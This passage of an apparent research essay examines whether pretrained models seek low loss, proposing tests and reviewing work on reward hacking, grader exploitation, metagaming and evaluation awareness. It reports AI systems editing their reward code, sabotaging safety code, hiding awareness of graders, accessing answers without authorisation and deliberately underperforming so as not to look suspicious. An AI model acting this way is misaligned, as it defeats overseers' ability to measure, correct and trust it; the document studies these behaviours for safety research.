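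A cleaner test would compare the same kind of text with and without a warning that it will go unscored. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) shows how such warnings might work, though for a different purpose. Its method put a marker before hazardous sentences and excluded only the marker from the loss, so the model learned to read the marker but not to write it, and still learned to predict the sentences. Experimenters could use one marker for scored passages and another for unscored ones, and then swap them. A data-modeler with good estimates should predict equally well after either marker. However, worse predictions after the "unscored" marker could again be drift, because training never corrected the model's outputs there. Changing only what the model believes about the scoring would avoid that problem.

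### Recorded text that the model knows to be wrong

Suppose many documents in a training set give the wrong year for a battle, and the model has worked out the right one. A loss-seeker and a data-modeler would both predict the wrong year, the first because its prediction will be scored against that token and the second because that year appears in the documents. Only a predictor that tracked the battle itself would give the right year, and training would soon teach it to give the wrong one. Repeating a known error is therefore not evidence of loss-seeking, though it might look like trying to please a grader.

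A loss-seeker and a data-modeler could make different predictions if the token scored as correct were not the one that appears next in the text. In ordinary training, they are the same token. In some runs, Yuan and colleagues changed the tokens that the network had to predict but left the original text in place as context. After training, a model might face a similar mismatch, with good reason to believe that a document continues with "1815" but that the scoring program will count "1816" as correct. A loss-seeker whose goal included this score would predict 1816. A data-modeler that tracks the document would predict 1815, but one that tracks whatever the program treats as correct would also predict 1816. Ordinary training gives no reason to prefer either kind of data-modeler, because the document and the scoring program always agree.

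Training on such mismatches could not settle this. If a program sometimes replaces the correct answer with a random token, the best prediction changes in the same way as under label smoothing, and gradient descent would teach a data-modeler to make that change too. The test has to use a mismatch that the model has not trained on. Even then, mentioning "1816" in the prompt may make the model more likely to predict it.

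### Editing the loss or choosing the data

A more dramatic test would give the model power over its own loss. An actual-loss seeker that could edit the program might make the program report a loss of zero. Turner distinguishes between goals such a model could have, and its behavior would depend on which one it had. If it wanted a low number in the computer's memory, it would overwrite the number. If it wanted its predictions to match the tokens that come next, it would instead replace the document with something easy to predict, such as one word repeated a thousand times. Neither an as-if seeker nor a data-modeler would have a reason to do these things. The as-if seeker predicts what the training set would contain and takes that as given, and the data-modeler has no preference about its score.

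But many actual-loss seekers would not tamper either. A base model outputs only probabilities, so another program must turn them into actions. Suppose one program scores the model's predictions against a human-written document, while another samples tokens from the same predictions and runs them as commands. To issue a command, the model has to move probability away from the words in the document, which raises its loss immediately, while the benefit comes only later. A myopic loss-seeker would not do this unless a single token were enough to alter the loss. Mallen similarly argues that reward-seekers that care only about the return on a single action could hardly take over the world with one action, though they might behave just like other reward-seekers in ordinary tasks.

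A non-myopic loss-seeker that understood the consequences would have reason to tamper with its loss. Suppose the command to do so takes 20 tokens, each of which adds an extra 5 nats to its loss, for a total of 100. If its loss is normally about 2 nats per token, setting the loss to zero for the next 1,000 tokens would save about 2,000 nats, far more than the command adds. A model that leaves its loss alone could therefore still be a myopic or as-if loss-seeker.

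Letting a model choose its training data raises similar problems. A non-myopic actual-loss seeker would favor predictable text, but an experimenter who asks a model to pick the data "on which it will do best" has practically asked for predictable text. A data-modeler might choose it because a person given that request would. It might also choose varied, well-written text because the prompt reads like a guide to building good datasets.

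### The story may call for tampering

A model that tampers with its loss may only be continuing a story. A prompt that describes an AI system with access to its own loss resembles much fiction, research and online discussion in which such a system interferes with its score. Given this prompt, a data-modeler will predict what the AI does next, and in many stories the AI tampers. If a program then runs the predicted text as a command, the loss changes, even though the model did not produce the text in order to change it.

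Suppose a data-modeler would tamper in 60% of trials because the prompt reads like a story about tampering, and a loss-seeker would tamper in 90%. Seeing the model tamper once multiplies the odds on the loss-seeker by only 1.5. Someone who started at 4 to 1 in favor of the data-modeler would still favor it by 8 to 3. The evidence would be even weaker if the loss-seeker classified the prompt as a training document, because it would then continue the story exactly as the data-modeler does.

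Descriptions of AI behavior can affect what a model does, even outside stories. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a base model with 120 billion weights on documents about AI systems that behave badly only when a special marker is present. They then fine-tuned it to give dangerous advice with the marker in its prompt, and tested it without the marker. It gave such advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model trained in nearly the same way but without the documents. The effect was not reliable in smaller and larger models of the same family, and prompts that resembled the ones from fine-tuning could bring the bad behavior back. Still, the result makes it plausible that a model could tamper because its training data describes AI systems that do.

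Experimenters can partly control for this. They could replace the AI in the prompt with a clerk who can edit a personal performance record, or with a different AI whose loss has no bearing on the model's own. If the model tampers just as often in these versions, it is probably following the story. A stronger test would remove the story. For example, experimenters could make the model's loss depend on which of two file names it chooses, and give it a way to learn this. No familiar plot would favor the choice that lowers the loss, so a model that kept finding that choice across many unrelated tasks would be hard to explain as a data-modeler.

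### Honest tests

Mallen proposes that developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container, and see what it does. These "honest tests" are meant for reward-seekers. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should set that reward to its maximum, even if it understands that the developers may then decide not to deploy it. A model with longer-term aims might decline the offer because accepting could hurt its chances of deployment. The test can therefore miss what Mallen calls influence-seekers, which will give up reward to shape how the deployed AI behaves.

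But the model may not believe the offer. As Mallen points out, it can't know that the developers won't interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and train it not to do so again. Developers could try to build a reputation for honesty or train the model to be trusting, but both approaches may fail. If they train against the behavior that the test reveals, the model may just learn that such offers are false, and it would then pass later tests with its motives unchanged. The training might also replace a reward-seeker with an influence-seeker that is harder to detect.

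To make the offer true for a base model, someone has to compute a loss on its predictions during the test, since otherwise there is no score to control. The model also receives the offer as text, and its training data contain many fictional offers and tricks. An as-if seeker would treat the offer as one more training document and continue it. An actual-loss seeker would have to decide whether the offer was real. With the figures from the tampering example, a non-myopic one that wanted to minimize its total loss would accept if it assigned more than a 5% chance to the edit working, because a 5% chance of saving 2,000 nats offsets the 100 nats that accepting would add. If it assigned a lower chance, it would decline and look like a data-modeler.

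Experimenters might make the offer more believable by first letting the model make small edits and showing it the resulting losses in its context. This would also show a data-modeler how the text tends to continue, so it would need the same controls as any other tampering test. The difference between a sincere offer and a story about one matters a great deal to an actual-loss seeker, but it may not show in the model's output.

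The table compares these settings with two others: predictions that influence outcomes, and graders that a model can exploit.

| Setting | Loss-seeker's conduct | Data-modeler's conduct | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction influences the outcome | If consequence-aware, misreports when this makes the outcome predictable enough to lower its loss | Reports its estimate, with or without the effect of the report | Retraining or selection can favor predictable outcomes without any loss-seeking |
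| Nobody computes a loss | As-if seeker: reports its estimate. Actual-loss seeker: indifferent if certain, otherwise honest | Reports its estimate | Telling the model that nobody will check may change what text it expects |
| The prompt could not have come from the training set | As-if seeker: continues it as a training document. Actual-loss seeker: may conclude that training is over | Continues it according to its assumed source | Different cameras, and ordinary errors on unfamiliar text |
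| The program will skip the token whatever it is | Actual-loss seeker: indifferent if it foresees this. As-if seeker: reports its estimate | Reports its estimate | Training corrects neither, so ignorance and drift look like indifference |
| The recorded text is wrong | Predicts the recorded error | Predicts the recorded error if it tracks the text | A camera that tracks the scored answer gives the same output as loss-seeking |
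| The model can edit its loss or choose its data | If non-myopic and after actual loss, lowers the loss or picks easy text | Continues the text, which may include tampering | The prompt may read like a story in which an AI tampers |
| Developers truthfully offer control of the score | If non-myopic and after actual loss, accepts if it finds the offer credible enough | Continues the text of the offer | The model may not believe the offer, or may treat it as fiction |
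| A grader has a flaw that the model can exploit | Its counterpart, the reward-seeker, exploits the flaw when it expects a higher score | Writes what its training makes likely, whatever the grader rewards | Reinforcement learning can make exploiting flaws a habit |

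## Experiments on models trained only to predict

Networks with the same score on held-out data can behave very differently on other kinds of data. D'Amour and colleagues showed this in 2020 with fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. The classifiers scored almost equally on ordinary validation images, but their accuracy on corrupted images varied widely. Random starting points alone could therefore make two base models respond differently to an unusual test, without the models having different aims.

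Other experiments come closer to testing for loss-seeking. Some test whether a learner will make its own data easier to predict, and others test whether a language model does computation at one token in order to predict later ones better.

### Learners that make their data easier to predict

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a task in which a wrong prediction lowers the learner's later loss. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data caused by its own outputs. In each round, the learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so 0 is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, A will be exactly 0 in the next round.

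B has a variance of 1, so predicting $b$ gives an expected squared error of $1 + b^2$. Predicting just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the current loss but removes A's variance from the next loss. If A's variance is also 1, always predicting 0 for B gives an expected loss of 2 per round, while always predicting slightly more than 0.5 gives about 1.25.

Plain gradient descent almost never exploited this. It updates the prediction for B using only B's error in the current round, without accounting for the effect on the next round, and on average these updates pull the prediction back to 0.

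The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often ended up predicting more than 0.5 for B. The paper plots the size of this prediction but does not give a failure rate. A learner with a high learning rate follows the noise in B, so its prediction sometimes passes 0.5 by accident. If this happens just before the outer loop compares scores, that learner has an easier A to predict, and the outer loop copies it. Larger populations made failures more common because they contain more of these outliers, and shorter intervals did so because they give the outer loop more chances to copy them.

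None of these learners could be a loss-seeker, because each consists of two adjustable numbers and cannot represent its loss or the effect of its predictions. The experiment tests a learning procedure, and it shows that selection can make a predictor with no aims behave like a non-myopic loss-seeker. Because the learners are so simple, the good behavior of plain gradient descent here is little evidence of what a large network might learn to compute.

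Krueger and colleagues do report failure rates for a second task, which uses rewards instead of prediction error. In each round the learner either cooperates or defects. Defecting gains it half a point now but reduces its reward in the next round by a full point. The learner was set to value only the present reward, so it should always defect. One simple learner, which estimates the average reward of each action, nevertheless cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs without any outer loop. This required a specially chosen starting point, and from an ordinary one it always learned to defect.

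The failures arose because this learner usually repeats its last action. Its cooperative moves mostly follow cooperation and earn a reward of 0, while its defections mostly follow defection and earn −0.5. Its average rewards therefore make cooperation look about as good as defection. A learner can be myopic by design and still act as if it were optimizing for the next round, simply because its present action is correlated with its past ones.

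Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment every round, so that when one learner makes a sacrifice, another gets the benefit. With swapping, the results on both tasks were close to those without an outer loop, although learners in the second task still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were ten of them and selection happened after every round.

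Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation, in which a small network predicted which of ten types of article a user would click and the site displayed articles according to its predictions. Seeing an article made users more interested in that type, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra change occurred only among learners with an accuracy above 60%, while weaker learners caused less change than under ordinary training. Context swapping had no noticeable effect on the shift in interests, perhaps because the copies of the environment soon contained different users and needed different predictions.

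Pretraining on fixed text has no such feedback, but later rounds of pretraining might. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 essay, points out that language models write or influence a growing share of the text that developers train on. If developers repeatedly trained models on text from earlier models and kept the versions with the lowest loss, they could end up selecting for models that write predictable text.

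Hudson's toy experiments, described earlier, suggest that pretraining on historical data gives no lasting protection against manipulation, since it hardly changed the results when Hudson then trained the models with an incentive to manipulate. Neither set of experiments covers a model trained *only* on historical data and then used where it can affect outcomes, which is the case that matters for base models.

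### Do language models steer toward easier text?

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates three things people mean by saying that a language model looks ahead. The model might use predictions about later text to predict the next token, as it must when continuing a record of a chess game. It might use some of its computation at one token to prepare for later ones. Or it might choose its output so that the following text is easier to predict. Only the third would suggest a non-myopic loss-seeker.

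Evan Murphy and Megan Kinniment (2022), in *Steering Behaviour*, looked for steering with prompts that ask a model to choose at random between two answers. For example, answer A might be profanity and conspiracy theories, and answer B a friendly greeting. They measured how the model divided its probability between the letters "A" and "B". Across 1,088 such prompts, OpenAI's base GPT-3 models had almost no preference on average. Three of the four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on human feedback and demonstrations, clearly favored the friendly answer. The preference nearly vanished on 1,122 control prompts, where both answers were offensive or both were friendly. The prompts reused about 32 sets of answers in about 25 templates, so the results are less certain than the number of prompts suggests.

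Murphy and Kinniment expected a preference for "B" to show that a model was looking ahead to the words after the letter. They later realized that a myopic model might also avoid "A", because that letter stands next to offensive text in the prompt. The base models showed no preference, but this isn't evidence against loss-seeking. Both answers appear in full in the prompt, so either would be easy to predict by copying, and a loss-seeker would have little reason to prefer one.

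Their planned follow-up would compare prompts where the letter is enough with prompts that call for the whole answer. They would take stronger avoidance in the second case as a sign of non-myopia. One of them later commented on Hudson and Treutlein's post that the experiment was still in progress, and no results seem to have appeared. A positive result would be hard to interpret, because a data-modeler that estimates that the writer of a text rarely produces offensive sentences will also give a low probability to any token that commits the writer to one.

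Murphy and Kinniment also sketched a test for base models. Suppose the word "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training data. Ordinary English follows it 9,999 times, and an odd string of symbols, then a long run of the letter "a", follows it once. A data-modeler would give the odd string a probability of 0.01% after "this", but a model that steers toward easy text would give it a higher probability because the run of "a"s that comes next is easy to predict.

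The proposal has two difficulties. The first, which they acknowledge, is that someone would have to search an enormous training set for suitable strings, though experimenters could avoid this by planting the strings in a small training set of their own. The second is that the model's output affects what follows only when the model writes its own text. A non-myopic loss-seeker that expects to be scored on recorded text would also report 0.01%, so the test could detect only non-myopic loss-seekers that expect to be scored on their own writing.

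### Preparing for later tokens

A base model can give up accuracy at one token to do better at later ones without seeking low loss, because gradient descent produces this trade directly. At each position, a transformer computes internal states that later positions can read. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the weights as the network uses them at position $i$. The weights are the same at every position, but treating them separately splits the gradient into parts:

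$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ strengthen computation that helps the present prediction, and those with $j > i$ strengthen computation at position $i$ that improves later predictions. If the network has too little capacity to do both well, training will find a compromise between them.

This applies to a data-modeler as much as to a loss-seeker. Under teacher forcing, later losses depend on the network's earlier internal states but not on its earlier outputs, so training rewards internal preparation for later predictions but not distorted outputs.

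A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* illustrates this with Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. Suppose one part of a network predicts the tenth number, 55, and a weaker part predicts the eleventh, 89. If the first part output 55.0000000000034, the second could get 89 by adding 55 to the ninth number, 34, which is encoded in the decimals. But the second part receives the true text, "55", so the extra digits never reach it. They also raise the loss on the first prediction, so training would remove them. If the two parts share an earlier stage of computation, however, training will shape that stage to serve both predictions.

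Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much of this preparation occurs. They distinguish "pre-caching", in which a network computes something at one position that only later positions need, from "breadcrumbs", in which the computation that helps at the current position also helps at later ones. To separate the two, they trained some networks "myopically", deleting the gradient terms with $j > i$ so that training no longer shapes internal states for later use. These networks can still read the states at earlier positions.

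The first experiment used a task that requires preparation. The network receives a random number at each position. Usually it only has to repeat the number, but with probability $p$ it must output the sum of a sine function applied to each of the ten previous numbers. A small network can't compute ten sines at once, so it has to compute each one in advance. Networks trained in the ordinary way had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, while the myopic networks had losses between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. The ordinary networks prepared even when $p$ was 0.01, although any given sine then had about a 90% chance of never being needed.

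The difference was much smaller for ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained networks with GPT-2's design and 124 million weights on short passages from web documents.

| Network | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but reading the ordinary network's earlier states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the ordinary network's loss by 2.05 nats. The myopic network achieved 94% of that reduction without being trained to prepare for later tokens, so most of the benefit came from breadcrumbs. The third row gives the best estimate of how much accuracy on the present token the ordinary network loses by preparing for later ones. A network that only had to predict the present token, while another network supplied the prepared states, had a loss 0.02 nats lower. This loss of accuracy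 is small, and the ordinary network's training fully explains it.

The sacrifice may be larger in bigger models. When Wu and colleagues continued training the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size from 70 million weights upward. These models had already been pretrained the ordinary way, so part of the gap could come from switching methods. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* mentions informal experiments that avoided this problem by training models of up to 1.5 billion weights from scratch. There, too, the gap was small at the smallest size and larger at bigger sizes, but the author gives no figures.

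### Planning a word in advance

Language models also represent particular words before they write them. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts the best-known example, from work by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the next line. It normally ended that line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the internal features for that word, it ended the line with "habit".

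Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. The model must represent a later word, and this representation must cause it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit. They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". Models with up to 1.7 billion weights always predicted "a", while the model with 14 billion chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Suppressing the larger model's features for the later word made it choose "an" less often in these cases, and amplifying them where it had failed made it choose "an" more often. In rhyming couplets, even large models seldom planned far ahead.

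Other measurements find more planning in larger models. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), only the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models held clearly more information about the coming rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line than at the next position. *What's the plan?* (2026) finds weak signs of planning even in its smallest models, and stronger ones after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

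Much of this work uses models that have had such further training, so it is only indirect evidence about base models. More importantly, a data-modeler would plan too. Poets choose rhymes in advance, and people write "an" because "accountant" comes next, so a predictor that estimates the later word will predict the present one better. In a discussion under *Steering Behaviour*, one commenter took GPT-3's choice between "a" and "an" as evidence that it isn't myopic. One of the two researchers replied that the model thinks of "orangutan" in order to predict "an", and doesn't sacrifice accuracy on "an" to do better on "orangutan". A model's output would be evidence of loss-seeking only if it showed such a sacrifice and the model's training didn't explain it.

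### A direct test

No published experiment seems to test directly whether a base model seeks low loss. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes research on predictions that affect their outcomes as a search for algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. This research mostly doesn't address whether an ordinary pretrained model would exploit its influence on outcomes. Krueger and colleagues' tasks can't simply be given to a finished language model, because the model would first have to learn what its score is and how its output affects that score.

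One way to do this would be to let a frozen base model's own probabilities influence the next token. Experimenters would write long records in which each line gives a forecast for the symbol X, followed by the symbol that came up, X or Y. On the last line they would leave out the forecast. A program would read the model's probability $p$ for X, draw X with probability $f(p)$ and compute the loss on the result. The record would truthfully explain all this. The experimenters would then compare three rules:

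| Rule | $f(p)$ | Data-modeler reports | Consequence-aware loss-seeker reports | Loss saved by misreporting (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | $0.7$ | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Outcome moves toward the forecast | $0.42 + 0.4p$ | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.032 |
| Outcome moves away from the forecast | $0.98 - 0.4p$ | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.007 |

The forecasts in the record should be random, with an average of 0.7. X then occurs about 70% of the time under every rule, so a data-modeler reports 0.7 whether or not it accounts for its own influence. Random forecasts also give the model no example of a forecaster who gains by misreporting.

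The experimenters would first have to check that the model had learned the rules. If it has, then when the last line does include a forecast, say 0.9, it should predict X with a probability of 0.78 under the second rule and 0.62 under the third. They should also run a version in which a different model's probability determines the outcome. A loss-seeker should then return to 0.7, while a model that merely becomes more confident when it reads about influential forecasts would not.

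A variant could test for non-myopic loss-seeking. X would come up 70% of the time whatever the model reported, but a reported probability above 0.8 would make the next 50 tokens a single repeated letter. Reporting just over 0.8 would add 0.028 nats to the present loss. If the next 50 tokens would otherwise add about 2 nats each, it would also reduce the later loss by nearly 100 nats. In half the records, a report below 0.6 would trigger the repeated letter instead, so that a general tendency toward confident answers could not be mistaken for steering.

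If a frozen model's reports moved in the predicted direction under each rule, this would be strong evidence of loss-seeking. The predicted shift under the third rule is only four percentage points, so the experimenters would need many records to detect it. The shift also reduces loss very little, so a loss-seeker that calculated roughly might not make it.

Reports of 0.7 throughout would be weaker evidence for a data-modeler, because a consequence-blind loss-seeker would also give them, as would an as-if seeker that treats the record as a training document. A consequence-aware loss-seeker might give them too, if it failed to connect "the model's probability" in the record with its own output. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports that larger base models often recognize that they are generating text. One commenter agreed, but another asked for a reproducible demonstration, which the discussion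 doesn't provide. Experimenters should therefore run the test on the largest base models available and check separately whether each model recognizes that the record describes its own output.

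## Experiments with graders that can be exploited

Most experimental evidence about models that seek a score comes from reinforcement learning, which developers usually apply after pretraining. The model writes an output, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader might be a set of software tests, another model or a person. In pretraining, a model that matches the text gets the best possible loss. But a grader may give its highest scores to outputs that people rarely write, in which case a model that imitates the data scores lower than one that seeks a high score.

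### Imitating the data or maximizing the score

Suppose a grader runs a few visible tests on each program a model writes and gives one point if they all pass. Honest code, which tries to solve the task, passes 60% of the time. Test-fitted code, which might simply return the answers the tests expect, always passes. If 10% of the programs in the pretraining data are test-fitted, a model that copies the data has an expected score of

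$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.64$$

A reward-seeker that understands the grader writes only test-fitted code and scores 1.0.

More generally, if a model chooses option $i$ with probability $p_i$ and that option scores $R_i$ on average, the expected score is

$$J = \sum_i p_i R_i$$

The expected score is highest when all the probability is on the best option, whereas cross-entropy loss is lowest when the probabilities match the data. Many developers compromise by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting probabilities $q_i$. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best probabilities are proportional to $q_i e^{R_i/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best mixture in the example is about 86% test-fitted code, with an expected score of 0.94.

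The gap between 0.64 and 1.0 could reveal a reward-seeker at the start of training, but training soon closes it. Without the penalty, the average push on the logit of option $i$ is

$$p_i(R_i - J)$$

For the copying model, this is +0.036 for test-fitted code and −0.036 for honest code. At a learning rate of 1, about 33 such steps raise the share of test-fitted code from 10% to 90%. The model then scores nearly the same as the reward-seeker, without ever predicting how the grader would score anything.

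A model that starts with only 0.1% test-fitted code needs about 1,280 steps to reach 90%, and it spends roughly the first 1,250 getting to 10%. A sudden rise in cheating late in training therefore doesn't show that the model has just worked out what the grader rewards. If a model never writes test-fitted code, the grader can't reward it and the habit never forms. A reward-seeker, by contrast, could start cheating as soon as it read a description of the grader.

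### Different motives with the same score

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes which motives this kind of training should favor. It treats a model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence the model's actions in some contexts. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. In the paper's main example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a network that judges its work.

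Several very different motives would do equally well in this example:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants to keep its influence over the model's behavior, or wants something that closely causes this. A reward-seeker is the best-known kind.
- A *schemer*, as described earlier, seeks reward only as a means to a long-term aim.
- A *kludge* is a bundle of narrower motives and habits, such as satisfying faulty tests when there are any and pleasing the judging network otherwise.

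A model that wants to write correct code, as developers intend, usually scores lower than the other three because it loses points whenever a test is wrong and they don't. In the example above, a model that writes only honest code scores 0.6.

Training can also strengthen a motive that doesn't aim at reward. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine a model whose motive is to get a high number in the log files where developers record rewards. If the model edits the logs, the reward used in training doesn't change, so training doesn't strengthen the motive. But if the easiest way to raise the logged number is to pass the tests, training strengthens the motive as much as it would strengthen reward-seeking. So which motives survive depends partly on what the model can do.

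Since these motives earn the same reward, Mallen and Shlegeris compare them on other grounds, as the earlier arguments did for predictors with equal loss. Reward-seekers and schemers have an advantage because a single aim covers every task. Schemers have many more possible aims, but the extra reasoning they need may weaken if training never requires it. Kludges are fast but have no ready response to an unfamiliar task. When a model meets a new task and knows what would score well, training strengthens whichever general motive led it to act on that knowledge. But if developers use only a few graders, one habit for each may be enough.

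Mallen and Shlegeris also expect pretraining to strongly influence the final model. They think many current models finish reinforcement learning without adopting certain exploits because the models never tried them, as in the example where the share of test-fitted code starts at zero. Their framework may be of little use if chance events early in training strongly shape what a model learns later.

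The framework predicts which behavior survives but explains little about how a model produces it. By "motivation", Mallen and Shlegeris mean a description that helps predict a model's actions, and they don't claim that a matching mechanism exists inside the model. They acknowledge that any behavior fits such a description, since one can say that the model seeks to perform whatever action it performs. A reward-seeker differs from a kludge of habits in that it would change its action if it came to believe that another action scored better.

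"Reward" can mean several things. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen points out that some training methods reward each attempt at a task relative to other attempts at the same task. This could favor a model that tries to beat its other attempts and would sabotage them if it could. Mallen also describes a model that sees itself as a helpful assistant but has learned to believe that users want whatever the grader rewards. It would behave mostly like a reward-seeker, but might stop exploiting graders if convinced that users wanted something else.

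### Training on graders with known flaws

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., Anthropic, 2024), an early experiment on this subject, trained an assistant on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. It then tested the assistant on a new task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. The assistant did so in well under 1% of trials, but it had no direct training in this exploit, so some of what it learned from the earlier tasks must have carried over.

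*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), used coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. The researchers told a pretrained model about possible exploits, through extra training documents or a prompt, then trained it on tasks where those exploits worked. As the model learned to exploit the graders, it began to misbehave in other settings, for example by sabotaging code meant for safety research. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehavior remained in tasks where it acted on its own.

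This bad behavior may have spread because the model learned that it was the kind of assistant that breaks rules, not because it came to want reward. When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable, it still learned the exploits, but far less misbehavior spread to other settings. The exploits earned the same reward either way, so the difference came from how the model interpreted them.

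*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. During this training, the model reasoned more and more about how tasks would be scored, but the rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low. The model also showed no misbehavior on a subset of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests. Reasoning about graders, exploiting them and misbehaving more widely can therefore occur separately.

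### How often models reason about their graders

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often they mention a grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya count "metagaming", which is reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. It became more common during o3's training, in tests of both behavior and ability. Remarks that a task looked like a test of alignment, one kind of metagaming, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the behavioral tests, although the training included no such tests.

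Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a test where the model could falsify records to avoid a penalty, metagaming rose steadily while the length of its reasoning hardly changed. Incentives seem to matter more. In another test, the model learned that scoring *above* a certain level would block its deployment, and over training it remarked much more often on being in an evaluation. Such remarks did not become significantly more common when scoring *below* that level would block deployment, even though both versions stated that it was an evaluation.

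Safety training had mixed effects. Between the late checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from near the end of this training) and the released o3, metagaming in the record-falsifying test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and bad behavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test where high scores blocked deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance and other bad behavior rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the large drop in the first test means the model changed its reasons or stopped writing them down.

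Such reasoning is rare in ordinary use. Automated flagging followed by manual review found it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's recent internal coding conversations and in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures come from different models, so they are not directly comparable.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes similar reasoning when nothing in the prompt clearly indicated grading. In one case, a user asked an early version of the model to add a post to a scheduling tool and to keep hashtags out of the main text. The model asked itself what "the grader" would check and listed items including the required web address and the absence of hashtags. There were some implicit clues that the task was a test, such as an almost empty computer with a single usable program. Anthropic saw no clear cases of the final model reasoning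 openly in this way.

Anthropic also looked for cases where the model was aware of a grader but did not say so. It sampled tens of thousands of reinforcement learning episodes, recorded the network's internal state at fifty random tokens in each, and used a second system to translate those states into short descriptions. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions mentioned a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's writing did. In 0.5% of all episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its work to exploit the grader, though some of those prompts had mentioned grading. Anthropic considers these rates imprecise because it sampled only a small share of the tokens, which could make the 5% too low, and because the program that classified the descriptions may make mistakes.

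Rates vary with the task. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's system card for the later models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, puts hidden awareness of grading at about 24% in coding tasks with easily exploited graders, including 6% in which the model was actively exploiting them. According to passages quoted in a comment on the online version of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, most of this awareness seemed to be a passive belief that a grader existed, which a model can hold without exploiting the grader.

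The rates are much higher on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested an early and a late checkpoint from o3's training. The checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model aimed its action at the grader without writing about it. This could be hidden reasoning or a habit that needs no reasoning, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

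### From exploiting a grader to wanting reward

Exploiting a familiar grader is weak evidence of reward-seeking, because a model could do the same thing out of learned habit. The online version of Højmark and colleagues' paper gives the example of a model that always adds a command to skip difficult tests. It might have learned to do this because programs containing the command scored well. If such a model exploits the tests 95% of the time and a reward-seeker does so 99% of the time, seeing one exploit multiplies the odds that a model is a reward-seeker, rather than one acting from habit, by only 1.04.

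Some observed exploits are too elaborate for such a simple habit to explain. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to extract information about the task's secret tests. They also cite an Anthropic report on a version of Claude Mythos that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Both models used knowledge of how the grading worked, and Mythos also considered how its result would look. But a schemer or a model with a general habit of making its work look successful would also have reason to do these things.

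Developers can detect exploits by keeping a better grader out of training and comparing its scores with those of the training grader. The comparison shows that the model exploits the training grader, but not why. Mallen notes in *Fitness-Seekers* that a schemer may have to exploit the training grader too, because training would otherwise remove it.

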